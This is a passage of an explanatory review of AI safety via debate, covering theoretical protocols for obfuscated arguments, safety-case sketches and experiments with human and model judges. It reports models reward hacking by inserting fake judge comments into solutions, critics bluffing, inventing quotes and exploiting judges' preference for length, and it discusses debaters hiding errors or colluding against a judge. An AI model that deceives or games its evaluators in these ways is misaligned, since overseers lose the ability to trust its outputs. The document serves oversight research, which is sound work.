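Another participant asked whether Barnes had already known that obfuscated arguments were a problem only for completeness, and added that, if so, the result might not surprise her but should still matter to most people who knew about the problem. Barnes answered that she had always thought of it as a completeness problem, since it is easy to stop liars by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. In 2020 she and Christiano had asked how to tell certain long honest arguments from dishonest ones, and she did not think the new protocol solved the examples they had given.

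The mathematics was largely undisputed. In its announcement, the team acknowledged that the result did not settle whether most questions have stable arguments in practice. The team had shown that stable arguments exist when enough independent evidence supports the truth, but it did not know how often debaters could find such evidence or whether a judge could tell that it was independent.

Barnes is right about the original examples. Alice's list of ranges is as unstable as an argument can be, since one error anywhere overturns it, and so is a long proof in which every step matters. The protocol rejects both. It is still an advance on 2020, when Barnes and Christiano had no good rule for arguments that nobody had refuted. A developer who used the new protocol would lose some true answers but would have a reason to trust the answers that won.

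Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that the loss might be tolerable if important questions involve either mathematical claims or claims that rest on a lot of uncertain evidence. Debaters could support the first kind with proofs that a program such as Lean can check, and use debate for the second. This would not help with a claim that depends on a long chain of informal steps, such as the physics arguments in Barnes's experiments.

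### A limit for any set of rules

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026), co-written by Brown-Cohen and Lijie Chen, presents a simpler protocol for the same class of stable problems. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob can then either show that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the subclaims, in which case Alice loses at once, or choose a subclaim at random for the next round.

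If Alice says that 66 of the 99 studies favour the drug when most do not, she must be lying about at least 17 of the 66. Bob therefore has about a one-in-four chance of picking a lie, even if he knows nothing about the individual studies. After three levels, the chance that he has followed a lie all the way down is at least 1 in 64. Because an honest Alice never loses, the judge can repeat the debate. About 300 repetitions would catch a false answer more than 99% of the time, whereas the full tree contains 99^3, or 970,299, claims. If Alice says that only 50 of the 99 studies favour the drug, Bob objects that her argument is too sensitive.

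The new protocol gives stronger guarantees. It works on every question, not just on average, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Months earlier, the July revision of the prover-estimator paper had said that a guarantee on average was probably the best possible.

Li and colleagues also proved that no other rules can do much better. If the best way of breaking down a question has sensitivity ρ at each of d levels, the number of human judgements any protocol needs is at least proportional to ρ^d. In Barnes and Christiano's logical example, each claim rests on two others that must both be true, so ρ is 2. After ten levels, ρ^d is 1,024, which is the number of claims at the bottom. In the worst case, then, no protocol can do better than checking a fixed share of all the claims, even if the judge can see the whole tree and has an honest Bob to help.

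The proof treats human judgement as a black box, as all earlier theory of debate had done. A protocol that used some knowledge of how people reach their judgements might get around the limit. Opening the black box has led to much stronger results in other areas of complexity theory, but researchers there can read the code of the computation they are checking, which nobody can do with a human judge. Li and colleagues thought those methods were unlikely to carry over, though they did not rule out a weaker form. They also wondered whether Bob could exploit the limits on Alice's computing power.

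Chen, Kalai and Xi, a group at MIT, arrived at a similar condition in *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) while trying to do without the second debater. They objected that debate needs two equally able models, the right incentives for both, and one that tells the truth. They designed protocols in which a judge questions a single model. One kind works if a small fraction of wrong human judgements would not change the final answer, so the judge can check a small sample of them. Another kind requires the black box that answers the protocol's queries to have a simple algebraic structure, which might suit a database better than a person.

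Chen and colleagues consider the first condition natural because people make mistakes anyway, and developers could often meet it by asking several people and taking the majority answer. Li and colleagues point out that, for a single split, this condition is a special case of their own. For example, if an answer survives errors in 5% of the judgements, ρ is at most about 20. The MIT protocols also need a complete description of the computation at the start, whereas debaters can decide how to split a claim as they go.

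These results show that debaters can deal with errors neither of them can find, as long as the conclusion depends on a lot of evidence and no small part of it is decisive. If the conclusion depends on every step of the argument, better rules alone will not help. Theory does not show how many of the questions developers care about are of the first type.

### What a safety case would still need

By 2025 Irving was at the UK government's AI Security Institute, where he and three colleagues set out how debate might fit into a safety case, a structured argument that an AI system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) breaks this argument into claims and subclaims and requires a response to anything that might defeat them. It concludes that the argument is "not strong with current techniques", and that developers cannot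 rely on such arguments until much better techniques exist. Writing the sketch helped the team choose the research topics that became the alignment section of the institute's research agenda.

A theorem about which strategies win can be only part of such an argument. Developers would also need evidence that training finds those strategies and that the model stays honest once people start using it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues name two further gaps. Debaters might hide information in how they word their subclaims, and people might make systematic errors.

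Systematic errors are a serious problem for the theory because every protocol ends with a human judgement that it treats as correct. A commenter on the 2025 announcement imagined judges who always found claims with a negative tone improbable. One debater, Alice, could word her claims to suit them, and her opponent, Bob, would be penalised either for disagreeing with the judges or for contradicting himself. One of the researchers replied that debate is a fast way of evaluating a huge tree of human judgements. If those judgements are biased, the result could be unsafe even if somebody evaluated the whole tree.

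*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) recommends designing protocols around the known weaknesses of human judges. A protocol might require judges to assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments separately before choosing a winner, as judges in competitive debating do. Nobody has yet shown that this would be enough.

Others object to the way AI researchers use safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) points out that engineers in established safety-critical industries use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. Alignment researchers have mostly used safety cases to justify a system after building it. On this view, even a complete argument based on debate would come too late to do much of what a safety case is for.

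Irving has since left the institute. In an interview, 80,000 Hours introduced him as cofounder and chief scientist of Resolution, a new organisation working on aligning superintelligence. Its founders include other members of the institute's alignment team. The founders planned to have 40 to 80 staff within two years and to automate much of their research. Brown-Cohen remains at Google DeepMind, and his co-authors on the October paper are at the University of Texas at Austin and the University of California, Berkeley.

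## What have debate experiments with people and language models found?

The theorems assume debaters who play almost perfectly and a judge whose final answer is right. Most experiments since OpenAI's physics debates have tested a simpler claim, that ordinary judges choose the right answer more often after seeing a debate. More recently, researchers have also trained models on the judge's verdicts, as the 2018 proposal intended.

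### Judges who could open the text

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) used questions about science-fiction stories of roughly 5,000 words. For each question, one writer argued for the right answer and another for a tempting wrong one, and each chose up to three supporting quotes. The judges, 194 people hired online, could open the story but had only 90 seconds, which was too short to read it. They did better with the quotes than with the story alone, but adding the arguments did not improve their performance further.

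The writers had not answered one another, so the team next paid for rebuttals in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). The team also kept only the best 16 of 32 judges from a trial and gave them five minutes per judgement. Judges were right 74.8% of the time with the story and quotes, and 72.2% when they also had the arguments and rebuttals, a difference that could easily be chance.

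These results suggest that hearing both sides is not enough for people to find the truth. We can infer less from them about liars who hide errors, because the judges could look for the evidence themselves, which may have been a better use of their time.

### Judges who could not

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used hard questions from the same collection, but judges could not open the story and saw only the arguments and short quotes that the software marked as genuine. Nineteen people, twelve of them from New York University's debating team, took turns debating and judging. Judges could ask questions and choose when to stop, and they learned the right answer after each debate to help them improve.

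The baseline was consultancy, in which a judge talks to a single expert who argues for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer otherwise. It represents a bad case of training on human ratings, where a system learns to sound right whether or not it is. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, debate had no advantage over consultancy.

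The judges' mistakes suggest that better debaters would widen the gap between debate and consultancy. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In 52% of the consultancies they got wrong, the consultant had obscured the evidence, which a more skilful consultant would do more often. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues found something similar when language models debated about stories hidden from the judges.

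Samuel Bowman, a researcher on the New York study, said in his talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* that the 84% was reassuring and worrying. The participants had worked several hours a week for months, but judges still confidently chose the wrong answer to 6% or 7% of the questions.

### Missing information and missing skill

When debaters can read a text that the judge can't, one good quote can give the judge what they were missing. A judge who sees the sentence in which a character admits to a theft understands it as well as the debaters do. Michael and colleagues let debaters reveal up to 1.8% of an average story per round, so 56 rounds would have been enough to show the judge the whole story. By contrast, a judge who knows no physics can read every word of an argument about an iceberg and still be unable to tell which step is wrong.

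Debates about hidden stories are also unlikely to produce obfuscated arguments, in which another debater of the same ability as the honest one would also fail to find the flaw. Anyone who has read a short story carefully can usually find the passage that refutes a false claim about it. If the honest debater overlooks that passage, a more careful reader would find it.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, therefore added tasks where the judge saw everything the debaters saw but was less capable. They used nine sets of questions, including mathematics, logic, science and problems that include images. In the main experiments, Gemini Pro 1.5 debated and models of equal or lower ability judged.

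Debate beat consultancy on every task, but the team warned that consultancy was probably a weak baseline because the consultant had to defend a wrong answer half the time. A judge answering alone is a harder baseline. When an article was hidden from the judge, it did better with a debate than alone, though not as well as when it could read the article. When nothing was hidden, debate gave the judge little or no advantage over answering alone.

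The same study let the AI choose which answer to defend, which is closer to how people would use it. A judge who heard only a consultant was equally convinced by right and wrong choices. After a debate, the judge was much better at rejecting wrong choices and slightly worse at accepting right ones. Training on the consultancy verdicts would therefore have reinforced the AI's mistakes more than training on the debate verdicts.

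### When a critic helps

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked for what separates the successes from the failures. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or visual puzzle, and a critic could agree or disagree with it. The judge, a weaker model, saw the whole problem. In the baseline, the proposer defended its solution without a critic. The team's score penalised judges who approved everything.

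Debate raised this score by 7 to 16 points for three of five pairs of models and made no difference for the other two. Where it helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at this. Those judges also checked solutions much less often once a critic had spoken, and tended to summarise the criticism as if it were evidence.

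Most of the benefit came from judges approving fewer wrong solutions, which matters in training because each mistaken approval rewards the model for bad work. Rebuttals had no measurable benefit. Elasky and colleagues cautioned that five pairs are too few to establish a rule. Their later account, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), adds a maths test and reports that debate helps only when the judge is above a certain level of ability.

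This finding is relevant to obfuscated arguments because a critic who cannot locate an error cannot give the judge anything specific to check. In some of the pairs in this experiment, the critic was not skilled enough to find the error. A liar would use an obfuscated argument to deliberately prevent even a good critic from finding it.

Judges that are too weak for debate may do better with another format. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes that two AI advisers work through their disagreement step by step and give the judge a consensus. On average, the weakest judges did 6.3% better with this method than with debate, but the two stronger groups did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. The method doesn't protect the judge if both advisers share a mistake or want to deceive the judge.

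*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) tested debaters and judges of varying general ability on questions chosen to catch popular falsehoods. More capable judges did better, and more capable debaters did not fool judges more often. This is encouraging, but it assumes that the debaters oppose each other rather than cooperate against the judge. The same study compared debate with three other oversight games. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability between the supervisor and the system being supervised, but all four methods did worse as that system became stronger.

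### People and models as judges

Researchers often use models in place of human judges because models are cheap, but models and people can respond to debate very differently. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair, with three turns each and at most 100 words per turn. No text was hidden from the judges. The human judges were members of the public with no expertise in the subject, and about half began with a false belief about the general topic.

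Each judge chose a statement before and after the session:

| Judge and format | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The improvements for people and GPT-5.2 after a debate were statistically significant, as was Gemma's decline. The changes in the other two rows could be due to chance.

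The result with human judges is good evidence that debate can correct false beliefs, but it does not show that people reliably find the truth. The percentages are consistent with 53 of 92 judges ending with the right answer, which is not clearly better than chance. The debate group also began below 50% accuracy, so it had more room to improve than the consultancy group.

Combining judges helped people more than it helped models. When Carro and colleagues grouped human judges and gave confident votes more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussion after the debate did not improve people's accuracy further. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed their answers, a judge who alone had the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a judge who alone had the wrong answer corrected it 17.7% of the time. This result is a problem for the claim that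 lying is harder than refuting a lie, although panels of different models showed the opposite pattern.

### Training models to win

All these experiments used debaters that had not practised against the judge. Training could make them better at finding flaws or at exploiting the judge's weaknesses. An early attempt at training did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports the first success, again with questions about stories. The debaters still had to defend whichever answer the researchers assigned, so the experiment could not show whether training makes a model choose better answers.

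In July 2026, another team reported training Qwen3-30B, an openly available model, on competition maths problems that it solved in its own way. One copy proposed a solution and another criticised it. The judge was a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and could see the whole problem but not the correct answer. The team compared four kinds of training:

- The proposer earned rewards for correct answers, which gave a rough upper limit on what training could achieve.
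- The proposer earned rewards for convincing the judge, with no critic.
- The critic replied once before the judge decided.
- The critic replied, the proposer answered, and the critic had the last word.

The proposer became more accurate in all four versions. With the weak judge, its final accuracy in the two debate versions was between its accuracy without a critic and its accuracy when trained on correct answers. With a stronger judge, the four results were too close to tell apart.

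The critic meanwhile learned to exploit the judge. It condemned nearly every solution in harsh, emotional language, whether or not it had found a mistake. In the longer version, it first agreed that the solution looked right and then attacked it in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. After about 50 training steps, the weak judge's verdicts became much less accurate, mainly because it rejected so many correct solutions.

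The proposer kept improving anyway. The team suggested that a better solution still has a better chance of winning, even when it will probably lose. But each method was trained only once, and the team had spent more effort on the instructions for debate than on those for the version without a critic. The team also attributed the critic's behaviour to the rules, which rewarded the critic only for rejection and gave it the last word.

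### Debate against reward hacking

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, found that debate could reduce reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards by exploiting its judge's errors. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, the judge is also a model, and its verdicts supply the rewards. The team at Google DeepMind trained a model comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash on hard maths problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge could read the problem and the solution but not the correct answer.

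Without a critic, the proposer's rewards kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. It learned to insert fake comments from the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained these comments.

With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer and the proposer kept most of what it had learned. The proposer's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the team rewarded correct answers directly, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between those two baselines. Avoiding the later decline may matter more than the gain of only two percentage points at the peak, because developers who cannot check answers would not know when accuracy had peaked and so could not stop training there.

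This success depended on a word limit. In early runs without one, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and soon won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but made it harder to explain a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will probably hack the judge unless the rules restrain them.

The team then made the judge weaker by stopping it from reasoning privately and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. The critic began to bluff, inventing quotes and accusing the proposer of misreading the problem. Letting the proposer reply made the judge more reliable and brought accuracy close to that of a two-turn debate with the original judge. But the proposer's replies were also full of capital letters and accusations, so the extra turn didn't produce the careful argument that people had hoped for.

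In another test, the team rewarded the critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict. The critic learned slowly, even though separate training showed that it could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones. This casts doubt on the assumption that a debater who knows the truth can convey it to the judge.

This research experiment used a much more capable model than most earlier work on debate training, but it is not evidence that any company trains its released models this way. According to Elasky and colleagues' review of earlier work, critiques written by models have helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the models sometimes invented problems.

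### Does the critic need training?

Debate differs from ordinary criticism because the opponent is supposed to improve alongside the proposer. Without training any models, the research group Arcadia Alignment tested whether this matters. It generated 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution. It then picked the solutions a judge liked best to imitate a proposer trained to win, and the most damaging critiques to imitate a trained critic.

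On programming problems, selecting solutions for the judge's approval made them less accurate. Adding a critic corrected this, and adding a rebuttal helped further. Rebuttals also helped on visual puzzles but made results worse on formal maths proofs. Choosing stronger critiques made no detectable difference on any of the tasks, so a fixed critic seemed to be enough.

Kenton and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In their preliminary runs, a proposer trained against a fixed critic did no better than one trained with no critic. The results may differ because many rounds of training give a proposer time to learn how a fixed critic behaves, while choosing the best of ten or twenty solutions does not. Arcadia's main results also came from only 28 questions, and it acknowledged that its method could miss a small benefit from a better critic.

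### How reliable is reliable enough?

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) describes the earlier experiments as broadly measuring whether debate makes judges more accurate than consultancy does. Barnes objected to this kind of standard when she commented on the prover-estimator protocol in 2025. She wanted to know whether well-informed, well-trained human judges who engage deeply with each debate reach the right answer very reliably. She argued that looking for a statistically significant margin over a baseline requires so many debates that each one has to be cheap and shallow.

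A rough calculation supports her. Researchers would need about 250 debates and 250 consultancies to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as 84% versus 74%. Testing whether judges meet a fixed target can take far fewer. Judges who were right only 90% of the time would have less than a 5% chance of getting 29 debates in a row right, so a perfect record in 29 careful debates would be good evidence that judges had met the 90% target that Barnes's team set at OpenAI. Stricter targets lose this advantage, since the same evidence for 99% would take 299 debates without a mistake.

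One of the researchers behind the prover-estimator protocol agreed with her about standards. He thought that later experiments had been too weak to detect obfuscated arguments, and that researchers had therefore neglected the details of the problem. Bowman also wanted reliability but was willing to leave many questions unanswered. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, he said that a judge should stay at 50–50 if neither side has made a complete case, even when one side has clearly argued better. He acknowledged that this approach would not work for true answers whose simplest argument is too complex for any human judge.

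Researchers who train debaters often use a different measure. Arcadia Alignment cares mainly about whether the proposer's answers improve, because after training people would use those answers without holding a debate. By that standard, the July 2026 experiment partly succeeded even though its judge became worse. The standard is easy to apply to maths, where researchers have an answer key, but on questions that nobody can check, developers could not tell whether a proposer was still improving or had learned to deceive the judge.

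Comparing debate with a baseline, such as consultancy or a judge working alone, can still show whether the opponent contributes anything. Researchers learned from such comparisons that much of debate's early advantage came from hidden texts. But a debate that beats its baseline can be far too unreliable for dangerous decisions, as the human judges who ended at 57.6% show.

A very high score would not rule out failure in the worst case either. Judges might get 99% of ordinary debates right and still lose to every obfuscated argument, if such arguments made up less than 1% of the test. A model that learned to construct these arguments could use them whenever lying was to its advantage, and they would no longer be rare. Training has so far produced cruder tricks, such as bluffing, catering to the judge's preferences and writing at length. Those tricks were enough to beat weak judges, so training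 put little pressure on the models to learn anything subtler.

A direct test would give skilled debaters time and a reward for building arguments whose errors their opponents cannot find. No experiment since OpenAI's has done this. In the discussion with Barnes, another participant proposed asking whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, with only the debaters able to see the book's proof. A liar could present a valid proof that the book does not use, and the honest debater would have to argue from what makes a proof natural. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou built what they describe as the first complete version of prover-estimator debate with trained language models, to study where its incentives go wrong. They used reasoning tasks with long texts and answers that people can verify, so their test does not cover questions whose answers nobody can check.
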